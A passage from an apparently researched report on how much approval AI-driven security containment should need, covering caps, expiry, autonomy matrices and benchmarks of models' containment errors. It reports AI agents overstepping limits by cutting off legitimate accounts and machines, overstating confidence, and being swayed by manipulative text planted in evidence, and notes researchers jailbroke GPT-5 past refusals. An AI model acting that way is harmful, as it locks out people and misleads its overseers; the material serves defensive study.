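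The more direct safeguard is to cap how many accounts the system can disable without a person's approval. It might disable up to ten an hour, say, and need approval for the eleventh. In the VPN example, ten people lose access instead of several hundred, and the eleventh request alerts someone that the system is behaving oddly.

A cap can hinder the response to a real attack, since real attacks also involve many accounts. Microsoft reports that intruders create additional dormant accounts with high privileges so that they can return after losing the first one. An intruder who knew about the cap could set off alarms on ten worthless accounts and then use the one that matters. The cap therefore needs to be higher than the number of accounts in an ordinary attack, and reaching it has to trigger an alert that wakes someone up. Counting actions that share the same reason may also help, because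 a faulty detector tends to raise the same alarm repeatedly. This only partly solves the problem, as ransomware spreading through an office can also produce identical alarms.

Caps within one company also miss faults that are spread across many companies. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* mentions a user who reported about half a dozen blocked accounts, too few to reach a cap of ten. Only Microsoft could see the total. A vendor whose model acts for many clients therefore needs a cap across all of them. Microsoft's overview of attack disruption gives no limit on the number of actions, and neither do Blackpoint's two announcements. SentinelOne advertises spending controls, but these limit what a customer pays for investigations, not the number of accounts locked.

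### What a later reviewer can see

Someone who reviews a containment on Monday starts with information supplied by the system that acted. Microsoft's incident page summarizes the automatic actions and the assets they affected. Blackpoint's analysts receive the agent's full reasoning when it escalates a case. If either system missed the VPN log in the finance manager's case, the reviewer could read a coherent account of impossible travel and see no reason to question it.

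Containment can even produce results that seem to justify it. Microsoft's account of the QNET attack lists the absence of malicious activity after isolation among the results, but an isolated machine that had never been infected would also show no malicious activity. The stronger evidence at QNET came from before the isolation, when the computer had contacted an attacker's address and fetched a malicious file.

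Reviewers can check the underlying records as well as the summary. An earlier version of Microsoft's instructions on reviewing disruptions includes searches that find containment actions in the underlying event tables. Microsoft's *MC1461704*, a notice to administrators, points to audit records that the target system itself generates. These records can confirm that the software disabled the account and when it did so. To judge whether that was the right decision, the reviewer needs the original sign-in and VPN records from before the action, which the company has to keep somewhere the reviewer can search.

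In some respects, a later reviewer is better placed than someone who must approve a containment beforehand. The attack is no longer running, so there is more time to read the evidence. False containments also tend to come to light, because a locked-out finance manager will complain. But if the account belongs to a program, the program may fail for days before anyone connects the fault to the containment. At Blackpoint, analysts' decisions feed back into the model, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a lockout could make another wrong lockout more likely.

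### Expiry times and overrides

An expiry time ends the isolation if the review never takes place. Microsoft describes automatic isolation as time-limited, as it was at QNET, though its overview does not give the length. Expiry limits the harm to an innocent user whose case is forgotten, but it also releases a compromised machine. If isolation lasts four hours and the next analyst arrives in twelve, the attacker can use the machine for eight hours before anyone reviews the case. Isolation should therefore last longer than the longest gap between reviews, and a named person should get a reminder before it expires.

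Isolation can also take effect late. According to trackr.live, if a laptop is offline when Microsoft's software orders its isolation, the software keeps trying for up to three days. A laptop that its owner closed on Friday evening could therefore lose its connection when she opens it on Monday morning. A reviewer who finds on Sunday that the alarm was false would have to cancel the pending order as well as close the incident.

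An override has to work even when the usual tools are down. Microsoft's Defender portal had an outage on 2 December 2025 that reportedly lasted more than ten hours and kept many organisations from their alerts and threat-hunting data, according to *H-ISAC TLP White Informational*, a notice from the health-sector security group Health-ISAC, posted on the American Hospital Association's website. A team that can release accounts only through such a portal may be unable to reverse a containment during an outage. A second route, such as re-enabling the account directly in the company directory, is worth rehearsing. That route also needs safeguards, because Microsoft warns that a routine script that keeps all active employees' accounts enabled could undo a containment during an attack.

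The affected person also needs a way to report a mistaken containment. A finance manager whose account is disabled cannot do so by email or chat. She needs a phone number for someone who can look up the containment and check her identity, and who has permission to restore her account.

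## The case for setting approval by consequence

If software wrongly isolates a spare laptop, nobody may notice until someone needs it, and a phone call can then fix the mistake. If it wrongly isolates the hospital server that holds laboratory results, doctors may have to treat patients without them. Supporters of a third view conclude that one rule cannot suit both cases, because asking for approval on the laptop wastes an analyst's attention, while letting software act alone on the server risks harm that a later review cannot repair.

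Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that software can take actions with limited, easily undone effects with little or no approval. He thinks its authority should shrink as actions get harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what, and that some actions should be off limits. He wants an organisation's leaders to say which processes must not be interrupted and which can tolerate perhaps one or two percent of actions being wrong. He would set the limits in the software's permissions, because a model will only "probably" follow a written instruction to leave privileged accounts alone.

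### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser, known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, has turned this idea into a template, the Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarised for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Teams fill in one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. An agent that reads the wrong file alters nothing, but it can reveal the contents to people who should not see them. The agent can undo a Write, though doing so takes effort. Nobody can recall a sent message, an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices, and a deletion may be permanent. Each class gets its own level of autonomy, so the same agent might search logs without approval but need approval to delete anything.

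| Level | What happens | Nearest arrangement for containment |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work | No model involved |
| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts | Advisory-only |
| L2, Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves | Approval gate |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions | Contain first, review after |
| L4, Independent | The AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards | Contain first if the audits take place, otherwise full autonomy |

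Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because from L3 on, the AI can act without a person approving each action. Other scales use similar numbers with confusing labels. For example, *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also uses levels 0 to 4, but labels level 3 "human-in-the-loop" even though its agents involve analysts only in exceptional cases.

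Besides the level, each row names the person accountable for the AI's actions and identifies the gate, the point where someone approves, overrides or reverses those actions. It also describes the residual risk, which is the harm that remains possible, and the safeguard that limits it. The last column lists the events that reopen the decision, such as two wrongly removed emails in a quarter or a new version of the model, and the date the permission expires.

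Zeltser chooses a level by weighing how far a mistake would reach (its "blast radius") against how fast the team could reverse it. The AI may act alone only when the team could reverse a mistake fast enough. A team can sometimes justify a higher level by changing the action, for example by moving suspicious emails to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them.

### Whether disabling an account is a minor action

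Zeltser puts both disabling an account and isolating a computer in the Write class, because the agent can reverse them in the same system. *Automation maturity*, a page from an open-source SOC project, rates both "high" for blast radius, because they can interrupt someone's working day or take a production service offline. The project's software may take such actions alone only if the customer has added a matching whitelist entry. Slankamenac counts isolating one computer as minor but wants less autonomy for anything that changes who has access, which would include disabling an account.

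Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what undoing an action involves. Zeltser himself says that people can recover from a wrong Write "at a price, once someone notices". A locked-out employee notices at once, but it may be days before anyone notices that a payroll program has lost its account. The action is the same in both cases, so its class cannot determine how much approval it needs.

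Combining reach and reversibility in a single score doesn't solve this either. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which deals with repairing failed computer services, proposes a rollback confidence score:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here B is the action's blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered in the same incident, and r is how easily people can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. The software may act if the score passes a threshold the operator sets. The values of r come from 30 hand-labelled recoveries and range from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for rolling back a configuration.

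Suppose a team adopted this score for containment and gave disabling accounts an r of 0.90. Disabling every account in the company would score 0.90 even if it were the widest-reaching option. An almost irreversible action with an r of 0.10 and a tenth of the reach would score 0.91, so a threshold of 0.85 would allow both. If only one action is possible, B equals Bmax and the score is r, whether the action affects a spare laptop or a hospital server. A containment policy therefore needs a separate limit on reach, however easy the action is to undo.

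### Approval levels for the three actions

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria* covers the target in more detail. It has exemptions for listed service accounts and approval rules for administrators and executives, and it forbids automatic blocks on addresses that belong to critical business partners. It also requires a person's approval before blocking anything connected to a service tagged "Business Critical". However, it doesn't name the analyst who receives requests or set an expiry date for the software's authority. Zeltser's matrix includes a named person and an expiry date, but the team must work out which targets need protection.

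The playbook and Zeltser's test fit together reasonably well. The table below applies the test, which considers how far an action reaches and how quickly it can be reversed, to each of the playbook's targets. It assumes strong evidence, an accurate inventory and someone on call to reverse a mistake.

| Target | Disable the account | Isolate the host | Block network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | L3: one person stops work, notices quickly and can phone for help | L3: one laptop goes offline and its owner reports it | L3 if the block covers only this user's sign-ins; L2 if colleagues use the address |
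| Administrator | L2: a mistake may lock out someone who could reverse it | L2: responders may need this computer during an attack | L2: the block may stop remote repairs |
| Service account | L2: a program may fail for days before anyone finds out why | L2: other programs may run on the same machine | L2: a program cannot report the fault or choose another route |
| Critical server | L1 for accounts its applications need: everyone who relies on them may stop work | L1 for full isolation, for the same reason; L2 for a narrower restriction | L2: the server may need the address to reach a supplier or partner |

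The approval levels for the critical server are the most debatable, because waiting for a person to approve containment also gives attackers time to use the server. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attempted ransomware attack on a manufacturer through a compromised domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins and permissions across a company's network.

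Narrower actions reduce this conflict. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes a feature that restricts only the network functions an attacker is using on a critical server and keeps the server's essential functions running. This takes less than three minutes, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Campus Technology's *Reports Highlight Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (2025). A team that had tested the restriction on its own servers could reasonably raise it to L3 and keep full isolation at L1.

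In the running example, the company directory lists the finance manager as an ordinary user, so the table would let the software disable her account once the evidence was strong enough. That would be a mistake during the quarterly close. The playbook's protected list covers executives, and she may not be one. Someone in finance has to tell the SOC that her account needs L2 in the last days of each quarter, so the level depends on the date as well as her job. Her laptop also needs L2, because nothing points to malware on it and its VPN connection could make it hard to release from isolation. Blocking the foreign address needs approval if it turns out to be one of the company's VPN servers.

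Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that some protective actions, such as preventing a user from opening additional sessions, can begin before an investigation ends. Here, the software could start with a smaller step and refuse new sign-ins to the manager's account only from the foreign address. If she is only using a VPN, she can disconnect and sign in directly. A thief could also switch to another address, so the block gives investigators time but doesn't resolve the case.

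Her row in the matrix might then name the SOC manager as the accountable person and require the duty officer's approval, with a deputy for nights. The residual risk is that a thief keeps using sessions already open, and the safeguard is the narrow block. Two mistaken lockouts, a new model or a change to the VPN would reopen the decision, and the permission would expire at the end of the following quarter.

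### Who classifies the targets

In a hospital, security staff can recognise a domain controller, but perhaps only laboratory staff know that an old desktop computer in the basement runs their analysers. Microsoft software automatically sorts devices by role and importance, which helps in a company with thousands of them. Such software can identify a machine's role on the network more easily than it can determine how losing the machine would affect patients.

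The playbook relies on manually kept lists and suggests reviewing its criteria every quarter. If the hospital moves its laboratory results to a different server the day after a review, that server could go nearly three months without protection. Fixed settings can also go out of date. A Microsoft preview feature lets a company define which remote response actions it permits on its most sensitive machines. Nobody can alter these settings after deployment, which protects them from an intruder. But a machine whose role changes presumably keeps its old settings until someone deploys the software again.

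An outdated inventory does the most harm when the policy treats unlisted machines as unimportant. The playbook's do-not-isolate list does this, so an unlisted server gets no protection from it. The whitelist in *Automation maturity* has the opposite default, and the software may not act alone unless someone has added an entry. This is safer for high-impact actions, but it creates more approval requests where records are poor.

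It also slows the response in places attackers tend to target. AvivSharon notes that unmanaged devices often go unmonitored and make easy targets, so Defender automatically contains malicious addresses associated with them. An unknown device may be the attacker's way in or a machine that a ward depends on. Blocking only its connections to other computers that show signs of attack would be a sensible compromise until someone identifies it.

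### When minor actions add up

Suppose six people can release a company's payments, and each payment needs two of them. An attack sets off alarms across the payments team, and the software disables five of the six accounts. Each action concerns one ordinary user, so each passes at L3. After the fifth, the company can't pay its suppliers, although the software never acted on a server or an administrator's account.

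In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a similar problem with purchasing. Fifty software agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of unprotected exposure a day. A price alert then made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every order passed the checks on individual purchases, yet the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. The total stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand. Mohammadi names incident response among the settings where the same failure can occur, but did not simulate it.

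The proposed remedy is a shared loss budget. Before each action, the system estimates how much loss would remain after any recovery, adds this to a running total, and refuses the action or passes it to a person if the total would exceed the limit. The budget prevented an overrun in all 300 runs. A circuit breaker, which stopped the agents once observed losses reached the limit, let the total reach 2.2 times the limit when losses took time to appear. A SOC that waits for helpdesk complaints before pausing its software would have a similar delay.

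For containment, a budget could count each action by how much work it stops. Isolating a spare laptop would count for almost nothing, disabling the finance manager's account during the close would count for much more, and disabling the fifth payments account would count for far more than disabling the first. This would catch combinations of actions that a cap on disabled accounts would miss. The weights are hard to set because someone has to know, for example, that two people must release each payment. Mohammadi calls weighting such dependencies the central open problem.

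A budget can obstruct the defence just as a cap can. In the simulation, a budget equal to the company's limit let through all the routine purchases but only 14% of those made during the burst. A SOC would therefore need someone available to approve justified containments beyond the budget.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a different check for its SOC agent. It first runs each proposed containment on a simulated copy of the network to look for knock-on failures, such as cutting off the only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. That could catch technical dependencies, but the copy would not contain the company's rule about who can release payments.

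Attackers can also cause the pile-up on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) showed in a test network that simulated attack activity could make Microsoft's automatic containment disable accounts on a large scale. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the system disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. A laboratory test with 18 accounts cannot show how often this would work in a real company, but it supports keeping administrators at L2, because somebody must keep the access needed to restore everyone else's.

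Justified containment can also cause confusion. Enriquez describes a real incident from 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that their own software was imposing the restrictions, so they mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

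### Why the model's confidence should not lower the level

A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for skipping human approval, even when it is accurate, because it measures the chance of a mistake and not the consequences. If a model recommends disabling the finance manager's account with 95% confidence, about five in a hundred recommendations at that level would still be wrong. Those mistakes would be a nuisance if they affected spare laptops but could be dangerous if they affected hospital servers. Zeltser therefore advises requiring approval for far-reaching actions regardless of the AI's stated confidence.

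The confidence figure is often inaccurate too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident. The finding did not cover log searches, but they may have the same effect because they too can return incomplete or misleading results. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes the confidence scores in SOC tools as usually miscalibrated and unrelated to the consequences of acting on them. A cut-off such as "act alone above 90%" does not fix this, because improvised thresholds guarantee nothing about the error rate, as Li (2026) points out in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security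 Decisions*.

Asking the model to check its own work is unreliable. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 security alerts to dismiss or escalate. When one agent reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. A separate judging agent in the system they designed corrected 31 proposed decisions without making any correct ones wrong. An independent check can therefore improve the advice, but a mistaken server isolation is still just as harmful.

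Training can make an agent's stated confidence more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. In text-based simulations, the agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but it did not learn to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. In a SOC, such an agent might recognise that impossible-travel cases are hard but not notice that it had misread a particular case.

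Low confidence can still be a reason to require more approval. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence scores overstated their success but were still useful for ranking. If the model's score for isolating an ordinary laptop is unusually low, the software can pass that L3 action to a person. Isolating a server stays at L1 however high the score. Zeltser would lower the approval requirement only after a documented track record. A SOC that isolates laptops every week can build one within months, but a SOC that isolates a critical server twice a year will have very few cases on record before the model changes.

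## How often containment advice is wrong, and in which direction

A SOC that records its model's mistakes has to decide what counts as one. In the finance manager's case, the model could misclassify the alert by taking her VPN connection for a theft, or the reverse. It could also recognise a theft but choose an unsuitable action. Isolating her laptop, for example, won't stop a thief who is signing in from his own computer abroad. Or it could recommend disabling her account on weak evidence, before anyone has opened the VPN log, which would be right only by luck.

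Researchers have measured classification, choice of action and restraint, but rarely in the same test. A model can do well on one of the three and badly on another.

### How rare attacks affect the error rate

Suppose a model receives 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are real attacks. It correctly classifies 90% of the attacks and 90% of the harmless ones, and it recommends containment for every alert it classifies as an attack.

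| | Recommends containment | Calls it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Harmless events | 88 | 792 | 880 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Of the 196 containment recommendations, 88 (45%) are wrong. The share is this high because harmless events far outnumber attacks, not because the model is worse at judging them.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any model, and the share of wrong recommendations rises as attacks get rarer. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If the model in the example read a million such alerts, it would flag 90 attacks and 99,990 harmless events, so 99.9% of its recommendations would be wrong. A team therefore needs to know how common attacks are among the alerts that reach the model after other software has filtered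 them.

For the model in the table, improving accuracy on harmless events would reduce the share of wrong recommendations much more than improving accuracy on attacks. If the model were right on 99% of harmless events, it would wrongly flag about 9 instead of 88, and about 8% of its recommendations would be wrong. If it were right on 99% of attacks instead, it would catch 11 more of them, but 43% of its recommendations would still be wrong.

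Missed attacks are harder to notice. Only 12 of the 804 alerts that the model labels harmless are attacks, an error rate of 1.5%, but those 12 are a tenth of all the attacks. An analyst who rechecked 50 of the 804 alerts at random would have an almost even chance of finding no attacks.

### Classifying and investigating alerts

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, measured both kinds of classification error. They ran two intrusion-detection tools over public recordings of network traffic with labelled attacks, and kept 135 of the resulting alerts. An agent built on each language model received an alert and part of the recording, examined the traffic with command-line tools, and decided whether the alert was true or false. The table adds up the results from their two collections of traffic.

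| Model | Attacks recognised, out of 55 | Harmless alerts recognised, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

Of the two strongest models, GPT-5 missed three attacks and raised no false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one attack and raised seven false alarms. At these rates, if 120 of 1,000 alerts were attacks, Sonnet would make about 118 correct containment recommendations and 77 wrong ones, so roughly 40% of its containment recommendations would be wrong. GPT-5 would make no wrong containment recommendations and miss about seven attacks. However, a model that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, which would mean more than 30 wrong recommendations in the same example.

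These results are good, but the task was narrow. The agent received each alert with the relevant traffic and one direct question, and it was not asked what to do next.

The benchmark also tested the models on full investigations. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts and wrote 229 questions about them, such as how the attacker got in and whether any data left the network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 11 models, answered every question correctly in 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Both got about four-fifths of the questions in an incident right on average, and a typical investigation was mostly correct but had at least one mistake. A wrong timestamp may not affect containment, but if the model overlooks a second infected computer, the team will leave it connected.

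Early mistakes also lead to later ones within an investigation. One of the most common reasons models failed a question was that it depended on an earlier one they had got wrong. If a model wrongly concludes at the start that a foreign address belongs to an attacker, it may treat everything the finance manager did from that address as part of the attack.

Newer models did better overall and gave up less often. GPT-4o gave up on about 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly, so its persistence produced more correct answers. In a SOC, however, a person can still take up a case when the model gives up, whereas a confident wrong answer looks like a finished investigation.

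GPT-5 refused some of the tasks on policy grounds, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round such refusals, to make it complete them. An ordinary SOC would presumably have got no answer from the model in those cases.

### What models do when they can act

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let models carry out containment themselves. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches the company's data and tries to steal it. A second language model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The defending model has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates. At each step it can search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a host, block a domain, reset a user or submit its report. The containment score counts only the actions the defender took, not what it wrote about them.

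Barnes ran four models on 40 incidents each.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

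The third column, which the paper calls a false-positive rate, is the share of incidents in which a model took at least one wrong action. For GPT-5.2, this was 33 of 40 incidents, or 82.5%. The share of containments that were wrong is much lower. All four models made a little over 0.4 wrong containments for every correct one, so roughly three in ten were wrong. According to Barnes, the models always identified the real threat when they acted, but they lacked restraint and went on to cut off something legitimate after containing it.

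Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful than GPT-5.2 mostly because it acted in fewer incidents, though it also investigated for longer. All 40 incidents included an attack, but Sonnet contained nothing in 15 of them. In the 25 where it acted, it made at least one wrong containment in 18, or 72%. When the other models acted, the rates were 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

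The published rates also show that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made at least one containment and no wrong ones in 7 of 40 incidents, while DeepSeek 3.2 did so in 11. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet had the same count but tended to make different errors. GPT-5.2 acted early and wrongly cut off legitimate targets in most incidents, whereas Sonnet waited and often left the attack running.

OpenSec's overall score hides this. It adds a point for each correct containment and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit, but subtracts nothing for leaving the attack uncontained. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score, 3.45, and GPT-5.2 came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 2.37, despite making wrong containments in the fewest incidents. Barnes warns against using the total alone to decide whether to deploy a model. The environment is meant for training, and Barnes deliberately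 left missed containment unpenalised so that models would learn to choose correct actions first.

Some of the evidence contained text meant to manipulate the defender. Crude attempts succeeded in at most 7% of cases for any model, while attempts that blended in with the surrounding material succeeded in 15% to 25%. Models that showed more restraint were not consistently better at resisting manipulation. The blended text influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than Gemini 3 or DeepSeek 3.2.

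Each model was tested on only 40 incidents, so GPT-5.2's 82.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 91%, and Sonnet's 45% with one from about 31% to 60%. The paper gives the number of standard-difficulty test scenarios as 20 in one sentence and 40 in the next, so some incidents may have been repeats, which would make the results less certain. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to act. No human analysts took the test, so the results don't show how many wrong containments an experienced person would make with 15 steps.

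All four models date from late 2025 and their makers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a SOC might buy now. Greater capability may not fix the problem by itself, since all four could already find the threat. Barnes's first attempt to train a model for restraint did not work either. After training in the same environment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made a wrong containment in 70% of incidents and a correct one in only 47.5%.

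### Letting the model abstain

If models act too readily, one remedy is to make them stop when they are unsure. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that tests for uncertainty by checking whether the model's predictions are consistent. At each stage of an incident, the model proposes three possible actions and predicts how many more actions recovery would take after each. If the three predictions are close, the system picks the action with the lowest prediction. If they differ too much, the system abstains, collects feedback on the action it would have chosen, and prompts the model to try again.

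The agreement score is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here N is the number of proposed actions, Tᵢ is the prediction for each one, T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how fast the score falls as the predictions diverge. The score is 1 when all the predictions match and approaches 0 as they spread out. The researchers set β to 0.9 and required a score above 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 score 0.82, so the system abstains. With whole-number predictions, any disagreement makes it abstain.

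They chose the threshold using 100 earlier cases in which the system would have picked a bad action, meaning one that did not bring recovery any closer, such as shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack. At that threshold, a bad proposal has at most a 5% chance of getting through, provided that new incidents resemble the earlier ones. The share of bad actions among those that get through may be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on how often the model proposes bad actions and how many good ones the check holds back. Similarly, the share of containment recommendations that are wrong depends on how common attacks are.

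Hammar and colleagues tested the method on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a specially trained version of DeepSeek-R1-14B, a fairly small model. The method needed 12.02 actions on average to recover from an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models, needed 16.21, and OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1 needed more. The paper calls this measure "recovery time", but it counts actions, not minutes. Removing the abstention step raised the chance of a bad action from 2% to 6%.

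The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. In the experiment, the feedback was a written explanation of why the proposed action would or would not work. A SOC would have to get this feedback by testing the action on a copy of the network or asking an expert, so about half of the requests would waste someone's time.

A model's proposals can also agree and be wrong. If all three proposals for the finance manager's case are based on the assumption that nobody at the company uses a foreign VPN server, they may all lead to the same prediction, and the system will go ahead. The check only compares the predictions, so it cannot detect a fact that is missing from every proposal.

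*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) used a simpler form of abstention, letting the model answer "uncertain". The starting alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". In one call, the model chose which searches to run on a web server's logs. In a second, it summarised the results, and in a third, it gave a verdict or requested one more round. The researchers ran each of four small models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on harmless logs from the same server.

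On the attack logs, 370 of the 400 runs returned "malicious", 23 "uncertain" and 7 "benign". On the harmless logs, only 2 of 400 runs returned "malicious", but 172 returned "uncertain". GPT-5-mini accounted for 100 of those 172, because it returned "uncertain" on every harmless run. It also returned "malicious" on every attack run. If a SOC contained only on a verdict of "malicious", following GPT-5-mini would have led to no mistakes in either direction, but analysts would have had to investigate every harmless alert themselves, which would be 880 of the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example.

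Repeating one case 100 times shows how consistent a model is, not how well it handles different attacks. Comparing results with and without the searches is more informative. When Eilertsen and colleagues gave the models only the alert and a short overview of the logs, without the searches, none of the 400 runs on the attack logs returned "malicious". Most returned "uncertain", which was reasonable given so little evidence, but Gemma 3 returned "benign" every time, as if a lack of evidence meant that nothing was wrong.

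### What practitioners report

Surveys cover real workplaces, but they don't measure error rates. In May 2026, ISC2, a professional body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them, all of whom used AI at work. ISC2 reported in its announcement of the survey (2026) that 89% had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. The full results are in ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026).

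ISC2 inferred the 89% from a question about who is held accountable when AI-recommended actions lead to incorrect outcomes. Half the participants said human decision-makers, 21% said it depended on how serious the problem was, 10% said it was ambiguous, and 8% said that nobody clearly owned the outcome. Just over 10% said they had not yet come across such a case, and ISC2 counted everyone else as having experienced one. Some of them may have been describing what their organisation would do, without having seen a case themselves.

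The figure counts people rather than recommendations, so someone who saw one bad recommendation in a year of daily use counts the same as someone who sees one every morning. The question also covered every kind of security work, so some wrong outcomes might not have involved containment at all, such as a badly prioritised software fault.

Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports similar results from a 2026 SANS Institute survey, in which two-thirds of practitioners said that AI guidance had steered them wrong at least once in the past year. The share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63%, but active use of AI also rose from 50% to 78%, so the increase may reflect wider use rather than worse advice. The two surveys are good evidence that wrong advice is a common experience, but they don't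 measure how often advice is wrong or whether it more often leads to false containment or missed containment.

### What simulations leave out

The finance manager's case depends on where the company's VPN servers are, whether she is travelling, and what is due at the end of the quarter, and these tests mostly lack such facts. Jajodia and colleagues removed company names, user names and much of the background from their incidents so that models could not recall published solutions. That makes the test fairer but also removes the kind of detail that often explains a strange sign-in. The defender in OpenSec can search logs and read emails but cannot phone the person whose account it is about to reset.

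In the attack that Eilertsen and colleagues used, the main evidence was 286 failed sign-ins for one user, all from the web server itself. In a real company, a scheduled program that still had the user's old password could produce the same pattern, and whoever looks after the server might recognise it immediately.

Missing context could make the published error rates too high or too low. A SOC that gives its model the VPN list, travel bookings and old tickets may get fewer false containments than these tests suggest. But the model may make more errors on real networks, which contain broken scripts, forgotten test machines and staff with unusual habits that simulated networks tend to leave out. Real networks also have incomplete logs, whereas Jajodia and colleagues assume that all the evidence is intact and accessible. A team can find out which effect is stronger only by running the model on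 its own past cases, without letting it act, and comparing the advice with what turned out to be true.

That comparison has to count errors in both directions, because a model can easily reduce one kind by increasing the other. It could avoid missing any attacks by always recommending containment, or avoid all false containments by never recommending it. With 120 attacks among 1,000 alerts, a model that never recommended containment would still be 88% accurate. The 99% precision figure that Microsoft gives for its detectors doesn't measure how many attacks they miss.

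A useful record would therefore list how often the model recommended containment, advised against it or passed the case to a person, with separate counts for real attacks and harmless events. It should also show whether each recommended action had the right target, since the models in OpenSec found the attacker and still cut off legitimate machines and users. To estimate the number of missed attacks, the team has to reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts that the model called harmless. The sample has to be large, because if 1.5% of those alerts are attacks, as in the example, analysts would need to recheck about 200 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

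## Whether analysts catch wrong advice

A mistaken recommendation to disable the finance manager's account harms her only if an analyst accepts it. The university SOC's tickets could not show how often analysts accept wrong advice. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by including seeded errors, which are pieces of advice they know to be wrong. They also need a comparison group that judges the same cases without advice, because some cases would mislead people anyway.

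Such experiments on professional security analysts are rare. The most informative is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent is part of Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant for security teams. It labels each email malicious or not malicious and gives a short written explanation. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, of whom 44 had less than a year's experience and 58 had more than three years.

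Each analyst judged 25 emails and could not go back to change an answer. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails that the agent called malicious came first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

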